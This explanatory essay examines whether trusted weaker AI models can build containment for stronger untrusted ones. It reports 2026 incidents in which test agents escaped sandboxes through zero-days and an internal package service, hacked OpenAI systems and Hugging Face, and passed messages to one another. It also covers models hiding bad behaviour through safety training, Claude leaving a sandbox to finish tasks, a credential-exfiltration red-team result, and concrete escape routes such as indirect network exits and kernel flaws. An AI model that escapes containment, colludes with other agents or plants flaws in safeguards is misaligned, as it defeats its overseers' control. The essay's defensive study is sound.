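# Using weaker trusted AI models to build containment for stronger untrusted ones

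## What does it mean for one AI model to build the containment for the next?

Suppose an AI company has two language models. It has tested the first for many months, its engineers use it every day, and nobody there expects it to sabotage its work. The company has just finished training the second, which is better at programming and at breaking into computer systems, and does not yet know how it will behave. To find out, the engineers want to run it in an environment from which it cannot reach the internet, the company's other machines or the logs of its own activity. They ask the first model to do much of the work of building that environment. If the engineers come to trust the second model enough after running it there, they may later have it build the environment for a third.

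This is a proposal for keeping AI systems secure as they become more capable. The hope is that a weaker model can build containment ahead of time, with people checking its work, that will hold a stronger model.

Companies already have AI models that can escape containment. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model and adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, which OpenAI had described a day earlier, in which the company paused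 an unreleased model after it left its test environment.

### Containment and its parts

Containment is the hardware, software and procedures that limit what an AI model can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. It differs from training a model to have good aims, which changes what the model is inclined to do, and from monitoring, which means watching a model while it runs so that people or other software can step in. Engineers put containment in place before the model starts, and if they do it well, it works even when the model is hostile.

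Some organisations treat an AI model as fundamentally untrusted and place their trust in the architecture around it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study of how organisations come to rely on AI, calls this "containment-based trust". One respondent, who leads AI services on a national government's platform for citizens, takes this position because the systems handle the personal data of millions of people. Having a model build the containment complicates the position, because people are then trusting architecture that an AI model partly wrote.

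The most familiar piece of containment is the sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts a program's access to files, networks and other systems. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that a web page could run without letting it read the visitor's files. A virtual machine is a heavier version, a simulated computer with its own operating system inside a real one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes several levels of containment in use. The company's chatbot runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session. The coding tool works on the user's computer, inside a sandbox that blocks network access by default. Cowork, a desktop agent for people who do not program, runs its code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

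A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do what a system should forbid. Security engineers call it a zero-day if the system's maintainers do not yet know about it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, which many sandboxes depend on. The flaw gave ordinary programs powers they should not have had, and it went undisclosed for nearly a decade.

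In security engineering, the trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes hardware, firmware and software in this set. If a sandbox relies on the operating system, the operating system belongs to the base, and a flaw there defeats the sandbox even if the sandbox's own code is well written. Designers therefore try to keep the base small. *Airlock* (2026) attempts this for AI agents by putting the component that enforces the rules and keeps the logs in a different hardware-protected virtual machine from the agent's. An agent that took over both its sandbox and the underlying operating system would still be unable to change the rules or the logs, provided that the second machine and the trusted parts of the hardware stayed intact.

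"Trusted" has two meanings here. TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* explains that a trusted component is one that the system's security depends on, whether or not it is secure. In AI safety, a trusted model is one that people have judged unlikely to subvert its task. The proposal uses a model trusted in the second sense to build components trusted in the first, so a mistake in judging the model can lead to a flaw in the components that the system's security depends on.

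### How containment became an engineering question

Writers debated "boxing" advanced AI, or confining it, long before any system was capable enough to need it. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge thought confinement impractical in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, ran role-playing experiments in which one person played the AI and another its gatekeeper, and some of the gatekeepers let the AI out.

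In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy turned the subject towards computer security. They reasoned that a prudent team would thoroughly test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, before using it, but that testing such a capable system may itself be dangerous. In the slides for a talk of the same name, Babcock asked what to do with an untested and possibly superintelligent AI, and answered with a list of properties that a container has to enforce. It should run only the intended code, have no unexpected channels in or out, keep accurate logs, reset securely and keep one test from affecting another. Babcock advised fixing vulnerabilities for short-term improvement and fixing the architecture for the long term.

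In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) distinguished three levels of containment. Light containment is convenient enough for a team that does not expect to need it, medium containment adds a modest burden, and heavy containment requires strong theoretical reason to think that nothing can get round it. They also searched public vulnerability records and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They still advised against writing a new sandbox from scratch, and preferred to combine different kinds of existing tools so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole system. In their view, good security comes from time and from review by many independent experts.

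Anthropic's experience nearly a decade later fits this advice fairly well. The long-established isolation software in its products has been dependable. In its most consequential incident, a network filter that the company had written itself failed, and an outside party reported the problem. This is one company's account of its own products, but it raises a problem for having a model build containment, because whatever a model writes is new. Such a model may do more good by finding flaws in old components and setting them up properly than by replacing them.

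Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a temporary tool for developing systems safe enough not to need it. Yampolskiy later sounded more pessimistic. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports that researchers had found boxing unlikely to succeed with powerful systems, and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The proof matters less for engineering than it may seem, because a container that denies a program the means to cause harm does not have to predict what the program will do.

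### Two grounds for trusting a model

A company can call a model trusted because it is too weak to subvert its task unnoticed, or because people have tested and used it at length and it has behaved well.

In *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for trusting models that are incapable of planning to deceive their developers. A model could behave well during training and testing only because it plans to act differently later, so good behaviour cannot rule out such a plan. Developers can, however, measure whether the model is capable of one. Shlegeris proposed a quiz on how to deceive developers and on the model's own circumstances, such as how much of its code a person reads before it runs. Developers would train the model on some of the questions and test it on others. If it still did badly, it very probably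 could not think a deception through.

People who sort models this way end up trusting the weak ones and not the strong ones. The test gives less reassurance the more capable a model is. Strong models are untrusted because the test cannot rule out disloyalty, not because it has found any.

One reader of the post objected that a model good at deception might pretend to be stupid. Shlegeris thought a model would find this hard to keep up on questions with known answers, because developers can train it directly to get them right. Another reader pointed out that the test assumes a model must work out its plan in a single pass through its network, while later models might spread their planning over many steps. The reply was a concession that the argument holds only if models have no private scratchpad. This condition matters more now that leading models reason at length before they answer.

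A reply in the same discussion put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, already close to a cautious limit on how capable a trusted model can be. If that is right, a model good enough to write serious security software in 2026 is very unlikely to pass a strict test that it be unable to conceive of sabotage. A company would then need either the track record or a looser standard, under which the model might conceive of sabotage but would be too clumsy to hide it from reviewers.

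It is less clear how much a track record shows. A long clean record is good evidence that a model is not careless and does not misbehave often, but much weaker evidence against rare, deliberate misbehaviour. In 2023 Shlegeris knew of no reliable way to tell whether a model could be trusted apart from capability tests, and expected the division into weak trusted and strong untrusted models to become obsolete if someone found one. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which models with hidden bad behaviour kept it through standard safety training by telling training apart from real use. Anthropic reports that its models, though better aligned than their predecessors on most of its tests, have sometimes left a sandbox just to finish a task.

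### Four jobs for a builder model

The builder model designs, writes, tests or verifies containment for another model. These four jobs require different amounts of trust.

An AI model can write the sandbox, network filters and logging used to contain the next model. *SideKernel* (2026) presents a sandbox for AI coding agents on Apple computers whose developer wrote the code with Anthropic's Claude. Humans made the design decisions and defined which attacks the system should withstand. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* (2025) explains why going further would be risky. If AI models only use a company's computers, they submit jobs, and the infrastructure limits what those jobs can access. If they also develop that infrastructure, they may be rewriting the operating system or the software that allocates the machines, which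 opens a large and confusing new area to attack. A company might still let them do this because new hardware needs new code, faster code saves computing power, or it fears that adversaries already know the flaws in off-the-shelf software. The essay leaves open how strong these incentives will be.

A builder model can also search existing infrastructure for flaws, so that engineers can fix them before the stronger model runs there. OpenAI made a similar argument for security teams in general after the July incident, Axios reported. Engineers can check a reported flaw by trying to reproduce it, so a false alarm mostly just wastes time. But they have no report to check if the model misses a flaw, or finds one and doesn't report it.

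Another approach is formal verification, in which a computer checks, step by step, a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification. Moon and Varshney had two Claude models write both the specification and the proof for PocketFlow, a small piece of software that sits between an AI agent and the outside world. The result covers every action that the software allows the agent to request, so it does not depend on the agent's intentions or ability. A separate program checked the proof, so users don't have to trust the models' reasoning. But they must still trust some of the models' work. Moon and Varshney's list of what is in the trusted computing base includes the mappings, written by the Claude models, that tie the abstract rules to a description of the actual program.

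The remaining job is to configure and maintain the containment, which means deciding which folders, network addresses and passwords the contained model gets, installing updates, and changing the settings as the work changes. For example, Anthropic at first ran the whole of Cowork inside a virtual machine, then moved the part that directs the agent outside because any fault during the machine's startup made the product unusable. The code that the agent runs stayed inside, and the company judged the effect on security to be minimal. A model in charge of maintenance would make many decisions like this, long after people had reviewed the original design.

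### The chain from N to N+1

Model N is the trusted builder, and model N+1 is the stronger model that it builds containment for. Model N+1 runs inside that containment while the company tests it and gives it work. If the company comes to trust model N+1, it may build the containment for model N+2, which may in turn build containment for model N+3. The numbers show only the order of the models, and the gap in ability between one and the next may be small or large.

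A handoff is the step at which a newer model takes over as builder from its predecessor. The first round has no handoff, since model N is the builder and model N+1 is only the occupant. If each round uses a new builder, containing every model up to N+k takes k builders and k − 1 handoffs, so reaching N+3 takes two handoffs. The company could also skip a handoff and keep model N as the builder for N+2, but that would leave a wider gap between the builder and the model it has to contain.

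In Redwood Research's terms, a handoff turns model N+1 from a user of the infrastructure into one of its developers. Although the company may have chosen model N partly for its weakness, it contained model N+1 because that model was strong, so the case for promoting N+1 has to rest mostly on its track record. Model N+1 acquired that record inside the containment that model N built, and the evidence comes largely from that containment's logs. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that an unsafe AI would have reason to falsify its tests and the systems monitoring it. If model N left a flaw that model N+1 could use, the company might have lost both the containment and its means of discovering the failure.

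## Why might a weaker model be able to contain a stronger one?

The chain of handoffs depends on model N containing model N+1 even though N+1 is the more capable of the two. The argument that this is possible has four premises:

1. The first builder model is trustworthy, so it will not deliberately weaken the containment it helps to build.
2. The containment that the builder produces, with people checking the work, holds the next model.
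3. With the next model in containment, the company can gather enough evidence to show that this model is trustworthy too.
4. The company can repeat the step, using the newly trusted model as the builder for its successor.

If all four hold, the company can contain each new model, however capable, with help from a builder it has good reason to trust.

This is an argument by induction. It starts with a trustworthy first builder, and successful containment and testing extend it from one model to the next. The most demanding premise is the last one, that both will keep working as models become more capable, because it covers models that nobody has trained yet and each extra handoff is another chance for something to go wrong. A company could still get some benefit from a chain that stops early. If the containment holds but the tests are inconclusive, the company can use the capable model inside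 the container, but cannot make it the next builder.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same structure for research on alignment, which means giving models the aims their developers intend. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1. They then produce a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that N+1 is not scheming (hiding its own aims while appearing to cooperate). If that probability is high enough, N+1 helps assess N+2. The hope is that if each model is only a little more capable than the last, the previous model will be able to do the extra research needed to align it.

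The argument needs each model to be only slightly more capable than the one before it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They do not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, and they think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research so much that people have very little time to notice and react to problems. Model N+1 might then be only slightly ahead of model N but arrive before engineers have finished checking what model N built.

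Repeating the step may also be harder than taking it once. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country could guarantee that its AI systems will never help it trample on other states, even after those systems have helped develop their successors. One possible answer is a system that refuses to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantee. But developers already struggle to steer a model's behaviour reliably, and steering that lasts for many generations would presumably be harder still. The containment plan is less ambitious because the company examines each new model afresh and does not rely on good behaviour being passed down, though it has to get every examination right.

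### What favours the builder

The builder model and the engineers work first. They can read the source code, attack the system themselves and fix what they find. The contained model may see only part of the system, and a failed attack may give it away. Buck Shlegeris makes a similar point about human spies in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024). A spy who would have succeeded on the hundredth attempt does no harm if the company catches and fires them at the first. A company can also watch an AI model all the time, whereas a spy can go home and practise on publicly available models.

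This advantage shrinks if the company builds its containment from well-known components, as Babcock and colleagues advised. Many of these are open source, so their code may have been in model N+1's training data.

Time also allows for testing. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, recommends having a team attack an AI's environment to see whether it holds. The team can try the steps of a possible escape one at a time, so that no single test opens a complete escape route. Carlsmith adds that even a team as capable as the AI might miss a route that the AI would find. In the bootstrapping plan, the attackers are model N and some people, so they may well be less capable than the model they are standing in for.

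A small design helps because an attacker's cleverness is only useful if there is a flaw to find. Model N+1 could be better than model N at every task and still be unable to escape a flawless container. The builder therefore needs to get one limited piece of engineering right, rather than outwit its successor in an open-ended contest. Shah and colleagues point out that AI systems will probably do more specialised work than human employees, so a company can give them narrower access. But a model doing useful work needs data, tools and a way to deliver results, and each of these makes the design bigger.

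Supporters of the wider plan also argue that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this is true of many tasks, including alignment research. In security, it is true of confirming a reported flaw, but not of confirming that no flaws remain.

One commenter on Shlegeris's post thought that having AI design a new security architecture would not work, because security has to hold against every attack. A company can test whether a new model its AI has developed is smarter than the last one, but a security architecture developed the same way may convince its makers and then fail against the first real attacker. Carlsmith likewise thinks it is substantially easier to recognise misbehaviour while it is happening than to find and close every way out in advance. Formal verification is meant to get round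 this problem by giving people a proof to check, when they would otherwise know only that a search had found no flaws.

### Making laborious security affordable

Shlegeris's post describes four security measures that companies already understand but rarely adopt, because they take too much labour or because nobody can oversee the people doing the guarding. It sets aside the familiar hope that AI will find and fix flaws in software. The post deals mainly with human insiders and assumes models that are not trying to subvert the measures. Shlegeris says that companies could use the same measures against untrusted models, and that the post mostly still applies if "humans" is replaced with "untrusted models".

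In monitoring, a trusted model reads each command an employee types, along with its context, before the computer runs it. If the command looks very suspicious, the model blocks it and alerts a colleague. If only somewhat suspicious, the model lets it run and marks it for review. Some companies already require a second person to approve sensitive actions, and with cheap AI labour they could review every action.

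Trust displacement means moving a dangerous power from people to a trusted model. For example, instead of typing commands themselves, system administrators would describe what they needed in English, and the model would do it. Someone who wanted to cause harm would find it difficult to hide a subtle trick in a plain description.

Security engineers have long recommended fine-grained permission management, which gives each person or program only the access its job requires, but it is tedious. Shlegeris's example is SELinux, a set of tools for controlling permissions on Linux, which is so annoying to configure that few people outside the military use it. Companies that use such tools tend to choose AppArmor, which is easier and generally considered less secure. An AI model could very quickly write a hundred lines of rules for one script, run the script, identify which permissions were missing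 and correct the rules.

The last strategy is investigation. Companies have software that detects suspicious events, but their staff don't have time to find out why each one happened or to understand the code involved. AI models could investigate many more of these events.

Permission management is the strategy closest to the builder's job, since deciding what a model can reach is part of containing it. Monitoring and investigation would help a company notice attempts to break the containment. Trust displacement makes it more important to judge the trusted model correctly, because that model then holds powers the company has taken away from everyone else.

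Shlegeris was very unsure how much these measures would reduce risk overall, but thought it plausible that they would be fairly easy to introduce and would make it much harder for insiders to steal large amounts of data. AI companies had no plans to adopt them at the time. A commenter with experience of security work doubted they would be so easy to introduce. Many organisations don't record certain kinds of network traffic because there is so much of it, so an AI model would have no records of that traffic to inspect. Managing permissions well also means working out how people could do their jobs with less access. Employees resist this, and at an AI company they can threaten to leave for a competitor.

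Some of that resistance disappears when the insider is an AI model, because a model cannot resign. But its users can still complain, and cheap labour would not have removed the pressure that led Anthropic to move part of Cowork out of its virtual machine.

### Who proposes the wider plan

Most proposals to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe have focused on alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists Leike (2022), Clymer (2025) and Carlsmith (2025) as inspirations. Leike proposed building a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones, so that people would not need to solve alignment for every future system.

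OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made this a company programme. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use it to "iteratively align superintelligence". OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. *AISN #14*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, explains that "iteratively" meant the first automated researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would then align a more capable one. The announcement covers training and testing methods but not containment.

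In Joshua Clymer's version, AI agents take over safety research from people and perhaps pass it on to more capable agents. Clymer mostly considers when the agents deserve that trust, but also discusses letting them run the measures that constrain them. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, expects AI of roughly human ability to do much of the remaining safety research before companies have broadly superhuman systems. Bowman discusses security mainly as protection against the theft of models. Bowman thought Anthropic would probably not give models full access to change its infrastructure without major advances in verifying alignment. Engineers would then keep much of the work that a builder model is supposed to do.

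Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work relevant to AI safety, though they see automation as a way to speed up alignment research and not as the main goal. Their first line of defence against a misaligned model is to train an aligned one. The second is to treat the model like an untrusted insider by limiting its access, sandboxing it and hardening its environments. If AI eventually does most safety work, it will presumably do much of this security work too.

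Carlsmith comes closest to describing the containment plan. *AI for AI safety* (2025) calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI labour for safety, but also suggests using that labour to improve the world's cybersecurity, which might change radically if AI could formally verify enough code. Carlsmith's later essay on controlling AIs' options discusses hardening the environment around an AI, both inside the company and in the wider world. Carlsmith thinks that building an environment able to hold a superintelligence would take superhuman work, and that people might get this work by bootstrapping from weaker AI systems they trust. The essay also mentions the danger that a model helping to harden an environment might leave vulnerabilities on purpose.

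Carlsmith wants this reliance on restricting AIs to be temporary. It is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent, whose labour can then go into research on giving AI good motivations. The four premises show why a company would need that research. Security engineering can support the claim that the containment holds, but it cannot show that the model inside is trustworthy, and without evidence of that the company has no model to take over as builder.

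### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

A commenter on Shlegeris's post raised the old worry that any AI system capable enough to do safety work will be too capable to trust. The commenter asked for a description of the model Shlegeris had in mind, so that readers could judge whether one like it would ever exist. The reply was that GPT-4 was already somewhat useful for identifying suspicious actions, and that the post was not only about models that companies should trust.

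Carlsmith leaves open whether there is a usable "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the measures people have taken to stop them. The range may not exist, or it may be so narrow that companies pass through it almost at once. People may also fail to get useful work out of the models while they are in it. But better countermeasures widen the range, and AI labour can help build them. Containment is one of those countermeasures, so a trusted model that builds it well could let a company work safely with more capable models than it otherwise could.

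The range of models that are capable enough for a task but weak enough to trust may differ from task to task. It could be especially narrow for building containment, because a model that can find subtle vulnerabilities probably knows a good deal about how to plant one. A company could start by having a model write permission rules for a single script, which takes much less skill than designing a sandbox. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes this kind of arrangement, in which people defer fully to AI on some tasks while keeping control of others, and predicts that it will become important well before anyone defers to AI on everything.

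The idea of a sweet spot also assumes that capability is a single scale. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and Carlsmith agreed that the picture leaves out such complications. They matter for containment because a new model might be only slightly better than its predecessor overall but far better at breaking into computers. The company would think the increase in capability was small, but the containment would face a much stronger attacker than the builder had prepared for.

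### Security systems as targets

The longest critical comment on Shlegeris's post is that the more a company hands over to its security systems, the more dangerous those systems become. Intelligence agencies value system administrators as targets because their accounts give access to so much. A security AI that reads every message, sets permissions and keeps the logs would be an even better target. If an attacker took it over, it could hide the attack, obstruct the investigation and make honest employees look like the culprits, even if it had been well behaved to begin with.

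The commenter accepts that engineers could solve these problems eventually. But the first few thousand operating systems and encryption algorithms were not secure, and the first companies to adopt AI-run security will discover its weaknesses.

Shlegeris had partly answered this in the post. Attackers inside a company cannot easily practise against its defences, and some of the measures can work without exposing the security model to text written by an attacker. For instance, an investigating model can often work from network activity records alone.

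How exposed a builder model is to model N+1 depends on its job. If it writes or checks the containment and engineers shut it down before N+1 starts, N+1 never gets a chance to influence it. Any flaws in its work remain, but N+1 has no running security AI to take over. A model that maintains the containment day after day is more exposed, because it holds real powers while N+1 is running. The criticism is a good reason to use AI heavily in design and testing and much more sparingly in operation, at least until people have more experience of how such systems fail.

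### Depending on AI for an unsolved problem

Some critics think it is a mistake to rely on AI for this problem. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that aligning AI step by step has an "ordering error", since people have to achieve alignment before they can safely and effectively use AI to help with it. In their view, such plans assume that alignment gets solved at some point without explaining how. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, held in early 2024 that humanity should not attempt the problem at its present level of intelligence and should first find ways to enhance human thinking.

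The plan also looks rash to people with no particular theory of how it would fail. The companies don't know how hard the problem is, but they think it is hard enough that they need AI's help. They would be using an untried method, and a failure could be catastrophic. In most fields, engineers in that position would not go ahead.

Carlsmith replies that AI will speed up the development of more capable AI in any case. If safety work is limited to the pace of human researchers and capability research is not, companies will probably soon have systems they cannot control, unless they hold back a great deal. Carlsmith supports holding back, and thinks it would remain extremely important even if AI could do alignment research. But a long global pause would be hard to achieve, so Carlsmith thinks it foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it. In the next essay, *Can we safely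 automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith admits that the attempt could fail in many ways but still concludes that people should try extremely hard.

A commenter in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's proposal, saw weak AI systems that help with alignment as a significant reason for optimism. The commenter also saw "tons of ways" for delegation to fail, so thought people should do alignment research themselves in advance, and rated the two efforts as about equally important.

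Carlsmith's reply gives a company a reason to try the plan, but it isn't evidence that the plan will work. The objection that the plan gets things in the wrong order is weaker against containment than against automated alignment research, because a company can choose a first builder that is too weak to sabotage anything unnoticed, and people knew how to build sandboxes long before they had AI to help. Containment also gives developers a chance to discover that they have trained a misaligned model and to correct it, which is the aim of the strategy in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*. The objection becomes stronger again when the company wants to use the contained model as a builder, because it then needs an aligned model and a reliable way to tell that the model is aligned, and a container provides neither.

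## What has to be built to contain a capable model?

Containment for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software) has several layers. Each layer depends on the ones below it, but sound lower layers cannot make up for a mistake higher up. For example, a flawless virtual machine does little good if someone has given the agent inside it open internet access.

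### The layers from the bottom up

The hardware has to stop programs that share a machine from reading or changing each other's data. It also has to let people cut the power or the network connection, whatever the software is doing.

The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, is above it. Even if an agent takes complete control of the operating system inside its virtual machine, the hypervisor has to prevent the agent from controlling anything else.

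The kernel, the core of an operating system, decides which files, devices and other programs each program can use. Many sandboxes are containers, which separate programs but let them share one kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose every container on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that exploited a flaw in it would still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them separate.

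Network exits are all the routes by which data can enter or leave. Engineers can easily overlook the indirect ones, such as an internal service that the agent can contact and that can contact the internet. In many of the tests at OpenAI, agents had no direct internet access but could install software from an internal service called Artifactory, which downloaded it from the internet.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that open other systems. An agent should hold only those its task requires, each should open as little as possible, and staff should be able to cancel them quickly. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems in July 2026, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

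A language model only produces text, so another program, often called a harness, has to read the text and carry out the commands in it. The harness must check every action against the agent's permissions before carrying it out. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders told Anthropic about three violations of this rule in its coding tool, Claude Code. The tool processed material from a project folder before asking the user whether to trust the folder.

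The last layer is people. Someone has to receive an alarm, understand it and have the authority to stop the agent.

### Guillotine

Most companies use ordinary hypervisors for the lower layers. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) argues that such hypervisors are inadequate for a model powerful enough to threaten humanity, and proposes a new kind.

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the virtual machines it controls. It leaves traces in the cores' caches, which hold recently used data, and a program can sometimes use these traces to work out what the hypervisor has been doing. Mickens and colleagues consider such leaks, known as side channels, unacceptable because they expect a hostile model to study its containment to find a way out.

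They would therefore run the model and the hypervisor on separate cores. The hypervisor's cores have their own memory, which is not wired to the model's cores. Control runs only from the hypervisor's cores to the model's. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read or change its memory, wipe leftover data from it or switch it off. It can also lock the model's memory so that the model cannot add or rewrite program code, which is meant to stop the model from improving itself while it runs.

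The model has no direct access to networks, disks or even the graphics processors that do most of its computing. It writes each request to a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor examines the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable, and can log it. Because the hypervisor does not share cores with the model, it needs much less code than an ordinary hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to prove that code correct.

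The design also has physical safeguards, with six levels of isolation. At the first level, the model works normally within the limits just described. The second level restricts its communications, and the third cuts them off. At the fourth, the machines lose power and switches disconnect their cables. The fifth damages the cables, so someone has to replace them by hand, and the sixth destroys the equipment.

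The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but cannot loosen it. Five of the seven administrators must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it. A model would therefore have to manipulate five administrators either to loosen its isolation or to stop the others from tightening it. If the hypervisor loses contact with the administrators' console, the system shuts down and disconnects itself.

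Guillotine is a design on paper, and Mickens and colleagues report neither a prototype nor measurements of how much it would slow a model down. Besides the simple hypervisor, its trusted computing base includes special chips, the physical safeguards and a misbehaviour detector whose workings the design leaves open. The hypervisor can inspect every request, but the detector must still recognise which ones are harmful, and that is difficult.

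Guillotine isolates the machine that runs the model. The agents in the 2026 incidents ran their commands on separate machines and escaped from them through software flaws and open connections, without needing a leak in the processor. A company using Guillotine would still have to contain the machines where its agents run commands, or move that work inside Guillotine's boundary.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

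Anthropic first sets hard limits on what Claude can reach, then uses training and monitoring to influence what it does within them. One reason is that asking people to approve each action worked badly. Claude Code originally needed permission for every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. When Anthropic added a sandbox where Claude could work without asking, the number of requests fell by 84%.

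The company adjusts the isolation to the user. A programmer can usually read a command and judge whether it is safe, but a Cowork user may not be able to, so Cowork's virtual machine is always on. The user's credentials stay outside it. The agent gets a temporary token for each session, and the company can cancel that token without affecting the user's own access. Users can let the agent read a folder without changing it, or change files without deleting them. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms run outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if an agent took over the operating system inside.

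Isolation makes these systems harder to oversee. Security software on a customer's computer cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect activity logs afterwards, but they cannot monitor the activity live.

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the defences by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address. Training and filters were little help because the request came from the user, as legitimate requests do. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking data from being sent out or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

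The failure of Anthropic's own network filter is more instructive for a builder model. The filter let Cowork contact Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to function, but did not check whose account received the data. An attacker could therefore have Claude send a user's files to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The filter worked as intended, but its designers had mistakenly treated the list of approved addresses as a list of safe destinations, when it permitted everything that anyone could do at those addresses. A builder model that implemented this design perfectly would have reproduced the problem.

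### The route to Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real systems during tests. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), summarises the main cases and links to the original documents. Green mentions Google as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios adds Meta.

OpenAI has published the most detail. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI released in August.

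| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through Artifactory. Around this time an internal team sees an agent with internet access it should not have. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop. |
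| 4–5 July | Artifactory crashes under the agents' traffic. Staff discover the break-in and take the service offline. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online and resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an attacker it has not identified. |
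| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster. An alert leads staff to begin stopping the tests. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and makes the connection public. |

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining several zero-days (previously unknown software flaws) in Artifactory. At Hugging Face, they used more zero-days and credentials that some of its users had exposed publicly. In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, but within about a day of the tests resuming, the agents were using another. Artifactory was in effect part of the sandbox's trusted computing base, because the sandbox could keep agents off the internet only if Artifactory worked correctly.

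Some of the trouble required no flaw. OpenAI reports that many agents shared one set of Artifactory credentials and used them to leave messages for one another there. Agents that were supposed to work alone could then share what they had discovered.

Late patching played a smaller role. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026), a security bulletin from a Linux supplier, made a kernel flaw public on 1 July. The company had begun to release fixes by 6 July and had released them for all its affected products by 14 July. On 19 July the agents found the same flaw on a machine beneath their test environment and used it to take control. Red Hat is one supplier among several, so the fix for OpenAI's machines may have arrived on a different date.

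Late patching therefore contributed to the break-in at OpenAI but not to the one at Hugging Face, which happened a week earlier by a separate route. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory without patching a "weeks-old" kernel flaw. That is a little unfair, because the flaw had been public for only five days when the rebuilt service came online, though it was 18 days old when the agents used it.

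The slow human response is harder to excuse. Nearly eight weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the alert on 19 July that led staff to stop the tests. Green writes that the security team acted only when Artifactory crashed. But staff already knew from an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, that agents in a cybersecurity test were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, and they let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

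OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

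Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. In an early August interview for the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, Mickens found the companies' explanations plausible but said that outsiders could not fully verify them. OpenAI's technical report came out later that month, as did a separate investigation of the models' behaviour by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

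### Connections left open

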